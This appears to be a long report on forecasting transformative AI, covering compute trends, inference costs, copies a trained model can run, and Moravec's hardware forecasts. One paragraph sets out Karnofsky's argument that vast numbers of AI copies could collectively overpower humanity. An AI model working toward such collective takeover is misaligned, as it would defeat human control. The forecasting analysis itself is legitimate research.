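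Algorithms account for most of the gap. The forecasters expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's data show it tripling every year, which halves the compute needed about every seven and a half months (own arithmetic). Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Alexander explains that AlexNet's task had become easy, and that efficiency improves faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

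The table applies both growth rates to Cotra's brain-sized network, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and keeping each rate constant (own arithmetic). Her own dates were later, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

| Effective horizon | Training compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.5e30 | 2033 | 2027 |
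| One hour | 2.3e34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| One year | 2e38 | 2047 | 2034 |

For a horizon of an hour, the faster growth brings the date forward by nine years. The choice of horizon matters about as much at the slower rate, where it moves the date by 14 years, so Alexander understates the differences between horizons when he says they hardly register. The brain's speed matters least, since a tenfold error in it moves the date by about three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. Moravec's dates were similarly insensitive to his estimate of the brain's speed.

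Two critics had spotted the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the continuation of Moore's law, and noted in passing that the figure for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had entered the trends in price and efficiency as single numbers rather than ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those Alexander now treats as the middle of expert opinion.

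Alexander's case that the anchors were sound is much weaker. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model, so nobody knows how much compute one takes. When he says the corrected model gives the right answer, he means that its forecast of about 2030 agrees with the current forecasts of many people in the field.

He also considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because the evaluation organisation METR has found that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience is needed during training to tell whether a change helped. As she suggested, a model that learned from quick feedback may complete a long task by combining short steps. No one has publicly reported a training run large enough to test the hypothesis. If algorithms became three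 times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a fiftieth of what a brain-sized network needs with a one-second horizon (own arithmetic).

The claim that no new approach has appeared can also be disputed. Alexander treats the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 as a change in the trend too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. His view is supported by the fact that they are still large networks trained by gradient descent. But they also use much more computation after training than their predecessors did, and Cotra's formula has no term for that. To this extent, AI has begun, well before 2040, to use computation differently from how she assumed.

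Crox's calculation is another reason to doubt that underestimating growth explains the whole error. He puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model and 12-fold in reality, a wider gap than Alexander reports. Yet correcting the growth rates only moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the training compute required from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. He based the lower figure on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research work, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1 per cent to full automation takes about a million times as much effective compute. Like Cotra, he forecasts the date from total training compute, but he estimates the amount needed from what existing AI systems can do instead of from the speed of the brain.

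## What does running cost decide once a model is trained?

Cotra and Crox both estimated when a developer could train the first system able to transform the economy. The system's effect on the economy also depends on what it costs to run. Running cost limits how many copies can work at once and how fast, and it affects the price of their work and whether one can fit inside a robot.

### From one machine to many copies

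When a training run ends, the developer can use the same computers to run the model. The number of copies they can run at once is

copies = training compute ÷ (length of the training run × running speed of one copy)

A run of 5e26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, needs about 6e19 FLOP/s if it lasts 100 days. If a human-level system ran at 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, those computers could run nearly 60,000 copies of it. The other brain estimates give very different numbers:

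| Running speed of one copy (FLOP/s) | Source of the speed | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Moravec, 1988 | 5.8 million |
| 1e14 | Moravec, 1998 | 580,000 |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | 58,000 |
| 2e16 | Kurzweil, 2001 | 2,900 |
| 1e17 | Bostrom, 1998, high estimate | 580 |

(Own arithmetic. Nobody knows whether a run of this size could produce a human-level system.)

The table uses the same number of useful operations per second for running a model as for training it, but computers usually do fewer when running one. OpenAI's 2018 analysis assumed that training reaches about a third of a chip's peak speed, while Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5 to 30 per cent of peak for running GPT-5. At 10 per cent, the 58,000 copies fall to about 17,000 (own arithmetic).

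Holden Karnofsky used Cotra's framework to make the same argument about a much larger training run in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first human-level system takes 1e30 FLOP to train and 1e14 FLOP/s to run. The training compute could then run one copy for about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the developer buys any more hardware. Karnofsky concluded that AI systems no cleverer than people could still be dangerous because of their numbers. In Cotra's formula, a longer effective horizon increases the compute needed for training but not for running each copy, so the training compute could run even more copies.

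Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that AI would arrive with the first affordable computer fast enough to run one mind, which suggests that artificial minds would arrive one computer at a time. If training a mind takes much more computing power than running it, the first developer to train one already owns enough computers to run a large population. Even if a machine learned as efficiently as a child, a developer who wanted to fit one lifetime of brain computation into 100 days would need a computer that could afterwards run about 116 adult minds at once (own arithmetic).

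Dividing the available compute by the brain's estimated compute may also understate how much work the hardware can do. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could spend about 1e25 FLOP a day on running models, enough to run about 100,000 brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each. It also made an estimate from tokens. GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 in an eight-hour day, which makes GPT-5's output equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

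Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It describes the brain-based count as about 500 times smaller than this, but its own figures imply a factor of about 70. At the median, each worker uses about 1.7e13 FLOP/s averaged over the day (this report's calculation), which is close to Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. The count covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so the similarity doesn't confirm his estimate.

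### How fast does a current model run?

Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 as an open model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The model uses 49 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 50 tokens a second, one copy needs about 5e12 FLOP/s, which is half of Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain, a twentieth of his 1998 estimate and a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's. Fifty tokens a second is about six times the human thinking speed that Epoch AI assumed. At that human speed, the model needs only about 8e11 FLOP/s, slightly less than Moravec's estimate of 1e12 from the early 1970s (own arithmetic).

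A computer can therefore write fluent prose and working code with less arithmetic per second than any early forecaster assigned to the brain. But 5e12 FLOP/s may not be enough for everything a person does. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems failed at, however much compute the systems used. The missing abilities may need a larger network, better training or a different design, and we can't tell which from the running speed of today's models.

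The figure of 5e12 also makes the model look easier to run than it is, because a chip has to fetch every parameter it uses for a token from memory. At one byte per parameter, producing 50 tokens a second means moving about 2.5 terabytes a second. An Nvidia H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, which is enough, but the chip would use only about half a per cent of its peak 16-bit arithmetic capacity (own calculation from the manufacturer's specifications). The parameters not used for that token also take up memory.

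Companies avoid most of this waste by batching, in which the chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for many users' conversations before fetching the next. Running one copy in a data centre is therefore cheap only because many others run beside it. Memory limits batching, because each conversation needs space for the text so far, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens for an agent working on a long task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes systems that run out of memory capacity while underusing both their arithmetic capacity and their memory bandwidth.

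Operations per second have become a poor guide to how many copies of a model a stock of chips can run. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the estimate assumes that each agent holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text. When Epoch AI checked the method against Kimi K3, one type of chip processed only about half as much as predicted.

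Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate on the supply of memory instead of FLOP/s, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones (summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*).

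An owner can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A single copy can't speed up indefinitely, because a language model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next. Amodei adds that a fast copy may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it is using.

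### Training more or thinking longer

A developer who wants better answers can train a better model or let the existing one use more computation on each question. This extra computation is called test-time compute. A language model can use it to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to produce many answers from which a program picks the best. A game-playing program can use it to examine more continuations before it moves.

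Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute can substitute for test-time compute in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible moves. He tested selected networks on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute.

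Jones was surprised that training compute and runtime compute were so nearly interchangeable, because choosing one move takes far less computation than training a network. He explained that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended Jones's experiment and found that the exchange rate depends on how well the program already plays. For weak players, a little more than 40 times as much search made up for a tenth of the training. As play approached perfection the trade disappeared, because neither a larger network nor a deeper search could do without the other. They also studied language models and other networks, and arrived at these estimates for models of about GPT-4's generation:

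| Kind of task | Change in compute per answer | Change in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks without specialised facts or skills | 10 to 100 times more | About 10 times less |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times more | About 100 times less |
| Tasks where a program can check many attempts cheaply | 100,000 to 1 million times more | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
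| Most tasks, in the opposite direction | At least 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more |

They had seen the third rate only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. A program can't check most economically useful work so cheaply.

These estimates came before the first reasoning models, which developers train to use long chains of thought well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares later models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70 per cent, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. This is near the low end of the range for ordinary language tasks. If the weaker models were also smaller, each token took fewer operations, so the ratio in operations was below 14.

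A company that serves many users has to count the cost of all their answers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that if a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other, it should use similar amounts of each. If Jones's rate always held, so that a tenfold increase in training compute replaced a fifteenfold increase in running compute, a developer would need the least total compute to reach a given standard by putting about 54 per cent of it into training (own arithmetic).

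### Does the cost of thinking persist?

A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over every user, but it pays for test-time compute with each answer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this recurring cost will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and replies to it.

Ord's first point is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs, so a developer has to pay for longer outputs to get the benefit. His second is that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. He compared two graphs of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only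 from about 33 to 66. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agrees that hard new tasks are expensive at first, but doubts that they stay expensive. It also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs and better training methods can change the slope considerably. Costs fall quickly once a model has reached a given standard. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year (own arithmetic).

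Other measurements show similar or faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's later study of five benchmarks found a 13-fold annual fall since 2023. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

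Per-task costs can rise even while prices fall, because people give the newest models longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more compute on the same task, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable spending. Another Redwood Research analysis looks at tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, known as their 50 per cent time horizon. It finds that the models attempt these tasks for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. Because half the attempts fail, each completed task costs about 6 per cent of the human price (own arithmetic), plus the cost of identifying the failures.

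For a fixed task, then, the evidence favours Epoch AI. Ord's argument applies better to the hardest tasks that models can do at any given time, which remain expensive until the next models arrive. A chip shortage could also raise prices. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. If this continues, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that users who need the best models will pay more.

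Test-time compute restores running cost as something to forecast, although in a different unit. Moravec needed the operations per second of a mind. A forecaster now needs the operations, and the price, of a finished piece of work. Two calculations suggest how much this could move a date:

- **First appearance.** Training compute for large language models has grown about fivefold a year. If extra thinking can replace a tenfold increase in training, a new ability appears about 1.4 years sooner, and replacing a hundredfold increase gains about 2.9 years.
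- **Affordable use.** At the rates above, the cost of a given level of performance falls 10,000-fold in about four to six years. Moravec allowed 20 years for the same fall, from a $10 million machine to a $1,000 one.

Training compute still has more effect on when an ability first appears, and running cost has more effect on when it becomes common. This holds whether or not reasoning models count as a break with Cotra's assumptions. The wait between an ability's first appearance and its common use is now much shorter than Moravec expected. These conclusions come from this report's own arithmetic.

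### Computers inside robots

Moravec was forecasting robots, which have to compute their responses in time to act on them. A robot that takes in ten images a second, as Moravec assumed for the retina, has a tenth of a second to respond to each. It can send a planning question to a data centre and wait for the reply, but it can't safely wait when it is losing its balance. Its own computer therefore has to be fast enough for perception, balance and movement, however much computation went into training the software elsewhere.

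One current computer of this kind is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in August 2025 and which Boston Dynamics chose for its humanoid robot Atlas. According to Nvidia, it performs about 1e15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and about 2.6e14 on 16-bit numbers, while drawing up to 130 watts. The first figure equals Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and the second is more than double Moravec's 1998 estimate. The developer kit cost $3,499 at launch, or roughly $1,800 in 1998 money, compared with the $1,000 or so that Moravec suggested for a robot's "brain". Although the hardware he wanted is now available at close to his price, no robot has the general human skills he expected to go with it.

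Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit than arithmetic here as well. Jetson Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, or about 27 gigabytes in a tenth of a second. A network that has to read all its parameters for each image, ten times a second, can therefore have at most about 55 billion parameters at half a byte each. At two operations per parameter for each image, running that network takes about 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the chip's 4-bit peak (own arithmetic). Networks that process images often reuse each parameter many times, so they use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. But a robot running its own language model can't spread each memory read across thousands of users, as a data centre does.

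## Were the early forecasts right for the wrong reasons?

Robots still lack general human skills, although the hardware Moravec said they needed is now on sale. Whether that counts against him depends on which part of his forecast we judge. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom each made four claims, any one of which can be true while the others are false: that computing would become cheaper at a certain rate, that doing the brain's work requires a certain computing speed, that human-level AI would arrive by roughly a certain date, and that this date would depend mostly on hardware growth.

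### Which claims have come due

The hardware claim is the easiest to check. By 2020, $1,000 bought 1e14 operations per second if one counts the low-precision arithmetic of graphics processors, which was up to a decade before Moravec's deadline. In 2023, $1,000 still bought far less than Kurzweil's figure of 2e16.

Moravec's forecast about memory has done much worse. In 1998 he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. He noted that computers had always had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, which gives the same 100 terabytes for a machine of 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to have both the speed and the memory in the 2020s. The $699 graphics card that reached his speed in 2020 has 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of what he thought a mind needed. At roughly $3 to $4 a gigabyte in 2020, 100 terabytes of ordinary computer memory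 would have cost at least $300,000 (own arithmetic).

Moravec later grew more cautious. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, quotes him as writing in 2009 that costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. That put brain-equivalent hardware between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and thought that recent prices matched his older estimate.

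Nobody can yet check Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. A system that did everything a person does at 1e14 operations per second would show that this speed is enough, though a lower one might be too. Failure to build such a system proves little, because the software may be at fault. Evidence from a simpler skill modestly supports the estimate. Moravec expected a program to need 10,000 MIPS, or 1e10 operations per second, to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, and the efficient image classifier that Carlsmith considered needs about as much to label ten pictures a second. But labelling a picture is an easier job, and Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 10,000 times higher.

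Most of the forecast dates for human-level AI are still in the future. Kurzweil's is 2029, Bostrom's is 2033, and Moravec's later ones fall in the 2040s. Moravec's informal forecast of "AI around 2020" has failed. So has his 1978 suggestion that human equivalence might come in the next decade, although it assumed a project costing a few billion dollars that nobody funded. Progress since 2020 has been fast, at least in software. Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* cites METR's estimates that the best model's 50 per cent time horizon rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. People now dispute whether the best systems are human-level at mental work,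 but none meets Moravec's standard, which includes moving about and handling objects.

Moravec, a roboticist, also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He compared those abilities to a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers mastered arithmetic first and chess later, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, while robots' hands still lag far behind. However, fluent conversation, which belongs on one of his peaks, arrived before reliable housework. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the more cautious of two forecasters expects economic growth to take at least 30 years to pass 5 per cent a year, partly because AI has made slow progress on routine physical tasks. If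 that forecaster is right, Moravec's forecast will be least accurate for robots.

### Three dates from one starting point

To judge the claim that hardware decides the date, we need to know what date a forecaster would have predicted if they had required the hardware to do something else. Suppose $1,000 buys 1e14 operations per second in 2020, and this amount doubles every 18 months. A developer has $1,000 to spend on a computer and 100 days to train a system. The dates below differ only in what the computer has to do (own arithmetic).

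| What the computer must do | Total computation (FLOP) | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Doublings after 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one mind | No total required | 1e14 | 0 | 2020 |
| Perform one lifetime of computation in 100 days | 1e23 | 1.2e16 | 6.9 | 2030 |
| Perform evolution's computation in 100 days | 1e41 | 1.2e34 | 66.7 | 2120 |

The ten-year delay for a lifetime comes from dividing its 1e9 seconds by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, which gives 116, or nearly seven doublings. This ratio does not depend on the brain's speed, so using Carlsmith's 1e15 would move the first two dates back by five years each and leave them ten years apart. The evolution date would not change, because small animals account for almost all of evolution's total compute.

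Under Chinchilla's rule, training a neural network that runs at 1e14 operations per second would take about 3e27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the forecast date would be 2053 (own arithmetic).

All these dates depend heavily on the 18-month doubling. Between Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti in 2017 and its RTX 5080 in early 2025, 32-bit operations per second per dollar rose only about 3.5-fold at list prices, or one doubling every 4.4 years. At that rate, the lifetime date moves from 2030 to 2050 and the evolution date to the 24th century. The evolution date is unrealistic in any case. Even if each operation used only Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, the computer it requires would draw about 35 terawatts, nearly twice humanity's current rate of energy use (own arithmetic).

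### How two omissions can cancel

Developers train leading models on hardware that costs far more than $1,000. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train. Doing that in 100 days requires 2.3e18 operations per second, or about 23,000 of Moravec's brain-equivalents. If a brain-equivalent computer cost $1,000 in 2020, a developer could have bought 23,000 of them that year for $23 million, while one limited to $1,000 would have had to wait another 22 years for a single computer that fast (own arithmetic).

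Moravec left out both the cost of training and developers' willingness to pay for it. Ignoring training made his date 22 years too early, if a run of this size was necessary, but he also priced a personal computer instead of a large project, which made the date 22 years too late and cancelled the first error. The $23 million is close to the $20 million that he thought nobody would spend to produce one artificial human.

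In 2015, Grace noticed the problem with the $1,000 price. A machine with human abilities could earn at least several hundred times what its "brain" cost, so buyers should want it long before the price fell to $1,000. If they would pay 300 times as much, the forecast date moves about 12 years earlier (own arithmetic). Developers had an even better reason to pay, because they can copy a trained model for millions of customers.

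The two errors cancel exactly in this example only because the budget equals the cost of the run. A fairer test is to fix the budget and vary the training requirement. The next table does this for budgets of $1,000 and $100 million, still assuming $1,000 per brain-equivalent and a doubling every 18 months (own arithmetic).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Brain-equivalents for 100 days | Date with $1,000 | Date with $100 million |
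|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | One lifetime at Moravec's speed | 116 | 2030 | 2005 |
| 2e25 | GPT-4 | 23,000 | 2042 | 2017 |
| 5e26 | Grok 4 | 580,000 | 2049 | 2024 |
| 6.5e30 | Cotra's network, one-second horizon | 7.5 billion | 2069 | 2044 |
| 1e41 | Evolution | 1.2e20 | 2120 | 2095 |

With a budget of $100 million, the dates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 fall within four years of 2020, when the computer to run one mind became affordable. The other three dates are at least 15 years from 2020. A tenfold change in either the training requirement or the budget moves a date by five years, so the omissions cancel out only if the training requirement falls within a roughly hundredfold range.

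The requirements for GPT-4 and Grok 4 fall within that band, but neither model could do everything a person does. The cancellation therefore helps explain why the AI boom came at about the time Moravec expected cheap brain-speed computers. It cannot yet explain when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows how much training that will take.

### What the hardware really cost

A price of $1,000 per brain-equivalent is based on a gaming graphics card running at its peak speed. Developers train large models on more expensive chips, which reach only part of their peak. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, has a peak of about 3.1e14 16-bit operations per second. At a third of its peak, the share OpenAI assumed in its 2018 analysis, an A100 performs about 1e14 operations per second, almost exactly Moravec's estimate for one brain.

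A run of 2e25 FLOP in 100 days would then need about 22,000 of these chips. Nvidia launched a server with eight of them at $199,000, so the servers would have cost about $550 million at list price, or 24 times the $23 million (own arithmetic). Part of the difference pays for fast memory and links between chips, which a large training run needs and a gaming card lacks. Large customers may pay less than list price, but they must also pay for buildings, power and the network that joins the servers.

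The developer still owns the servers when the run ends. If they last four years, 100 days of use accounts for about $38 million of the purchase price (own arithmetic). A laboratory that rents its computers may therefore pay tens of millions, even though someone spent several hundred million to buy them. The $23 million is a purchase price, so it should be compared with the $550 million.

At the 18-month rate, the 24-fold difference in price amounts to about seven years. It moves the date at which $100 million buys enough hardware for GPT-4 from 2017 to 2024. OpenAI finished training the model in 2022, which on these assumptions would have required a larger budget. If the chips reached a sixth of their peak performance instead of a third, the date would be another year and a half later. Reasonable changes to price, utilisation and budget shift the result by about a decade in either direction.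 The calculation therefore shows that the two omissions roughly offset each other, but not that they match to within a few years.

### The case for coincidence

Much of the evidence that Moravec was lucky is in the table above. His calculation has no term for training, and the two errors offset each other only because training GPT-4 happened to cost about what a large company would pay. He could not have known this in 1998, because nobody was training networks of that kind then.

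A forecast of this type is also hard to get badly wrong. Estimates of the brain's speed from 1e13 to 1e17 all imply that a $1,000 computer would match it sometime between 2015 and 2035 (own arithmetic). An AI boom at any time in that period would have made one of the early forecasts look right.

Moravec also made several attempts, following his 1978 suggestion with later dates in 1988 and 2009. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suggests that the 1998 paper may be an updated version of the same wrong argument, written after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. A forecaster who postpones the date whenever it gets close will eventually be nearly right, whatever the method.

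Gwern Branwen, an admirer of Moravec, wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) after the release of GPT-3. In it, he says he knows of no one who had predicted, with numbers, that abilities like GPT-3's would appear at that scale.

These arguments are persuasive about the date but less so about the direction of research. Moravec also predicted that machines would learn most of their skills from examples and that faster hardware would revive ideas that had seemed to fail, and two errors that luckily offset each other do not explain why those predictions were right.

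### Did the rivals do better?

A crude forecasting method can still beat the alternatives. Moravec reported in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Progress since 2012 has made their view look much worse than his. Gwern similarly says that experts in 2014 to 2016 confidently explained why larger networks could not get far and seldom admitted later that they had been wrong.

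Christiano and Shulman both made this case for Moravec's kind of forecast in their replies to Yudkowsky. Shulman added that forecasts based on measurable inputs do relatively well for technology forecasts, although the slowdown in price improvements had surprised Moravec and Kurzweil.

Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the same discussion that the hardware had already passed Moravec's threshold without producing human-level AI. In 2021, that was a fair objection to anyone who expected AI to appear as soon as the hardware did. It was not a fair objection to Moravec if, as Gwern reads him, he thought cheap hardware only lets the research start. Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected more generally that computing power might be the next best evidence available but was not necessarily good evidence.

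Nobody in this exchange scored a full set of old forecasts, including the forgotten ones. The defenders compare a few well-known forecasters with a vague expert consensus. That comparison is enough to show that people who watched hardware had a better sense of the pace than people who relied on the difficulties in their own laboratories, but not that an estimate of the brain's speed helped. A forecaster who simply expected AI to improve as computing grew, without choosing any threshold, would have done about as well. Legg now describes his reasoning around 2001 in almost those terms.

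### Access to hardware as a cause

Moravec wrote in his 1998 abstract that AI programs tend to improve at the pace that researchers get access to faster hardware. This reason for his forecast does not depend on when a computer can run a mind. On this view, cheap computers matter because they let researchers try many ideas and find a successful program through experiments.

Albanie traces this view to Moravec's 1976 essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. Moravec calculated that Stanford's computers were more than a million times too slow to match the optic nerve, and he called this shortfall a major reason for disappointing progress. He wrote that "With enough power, anything will fly," and compared his colleagues to the inventors who built flapping machines before the Wright brothers.

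Moravec's evidence in 1998 was the history of his field. For thirty years AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS, and progress was slow. After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and used about 1.5e14 instructions, which a computer matching Moravec's estimate for the brain would execute in about a second and a half (own arithmetic).

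Chess is close to a controlled comparison. It was one of the few areas of AI with continued access to the largest computers between 1960 and 1990, because companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily during that time, while most of the field stagnated. But chess, unlike robot vision, has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, which weakens the comparison. Moravec also noted that the game's prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as computers, so hardware cannot explain all of the progress.

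Deep learning is a better test of Moravec's account because it came after he wrote. At first the history fits his account well. Gwern points out that a graduate student trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics cards with a launch price of $500 each, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500 to build. That is very close to the price at which Moravec thought AI research would take off. Five years later, "Attention Is All You Need" reported training a transformer in three and a half days on a single machine with eight processors. Researchers could afford to repeat experiments like these when they failed.

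AlexNet and the transformer were both trained on machines slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain, 1e14 operations per second. AlexNet's training ran at about 1e12, a hundredth of that estimate, and the transformer's at about 2.5e13, a quarter of it (own arithmetic). Researchers therefore found two of the ideas behind today's systems before they had brain-speed computers. This supports the claim that access to hardware drives progress, but it gives no reason to single out 1e14 as the speed that matters.

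The history after about 2015 fits less well. The best results came from a few companies that spent far more than any ordinary researcher could, and most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from higher spending. Moravec had expected the owners of expensive machines to refuse to "waste" them on work that any person could do. He mentioned exceptions, such as oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where high returns justified access to the largest computers. AI research became another exception once companies expected to earn money from it.

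Access to hardware also did not decide which company built GPT-3 first. Gwern argues that Google Brain and DeepMind had the computers, money and people to build it before OpenAI did, but did not believe that simply enlarging a network would work. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, as saying that the ideas already existed and that the field lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would succeed. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled pictures as much as it needed graphics cards. Of the three things Sutskever lists as missing, Moravec's account covers only computing power.

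Still, some former sceptics have come round to Moravec's view. In 2004 Gwern thought it resembled numerology, since nobody had an algorithm that improved when given more computation. By 2020 he had changed his mind: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". Albanie spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simple system with far more training outperformed them. He now expects rapid progress to continue, because the hardware due in the next few years is so much more powerful than that of 2025. That conclusion follows only if data, ideas and money keep pace. Moravec drew his rule from decades when computing power was scarcer than any of these, and the rule may weaken if that changes.

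### What the right reason would require

A forecaster is right for the right reason if the prediction would have changed had the facts behind it been different. For systems that developers have to train, one of those facts is how much compute training takes. If training human-level AI took only one lifetime of computation at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, or 1e23 FLOP, a developer with $100 million could have done it in 2005, on the assumptions of the earlier table. If it took 1e30 FLOP, the same developer would have to wait until 2040 (own arithmetic). Moravec's 1998 calculation gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't include training compute.

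This complaint is fair only where training matters. Deep Blue had almost no training in the modern sense. Engineers wrote its program and tuned it with grandmasters' help, so the speed of the finished machine largely decided when it could beat Kasparov. Go required a different method. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6e23 FLOP, which would take some 50 years on a computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed (own arithmetic). A forecast based only on running speed works for programs like Deep Blue but fails for those like AlphaGo Zero. Moravec himself expected robots to depend increasingly on learning.

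Shulman defends Moravec by saying that Moravec never expected one lifetime of computation to be enough, since brain-speed computers first had to become cheap enough for research. Moravec's model of 1,000 researchers shows roughly how much computation this allows. If their workstations double in speed every year and reach 1e14 operations per second in year 20, the group will have performed about 6e24 FLOP by then, or 60 lifetimes at that speed. This is within a factor of about three of GPT-4's training run (own arithmetic). But Moravec did not calculate this total, and success in his model does not depend on it. With 100,000 researchers, each with the same budget, the total would be a hundred times as large, but the forecast date would stay the same.

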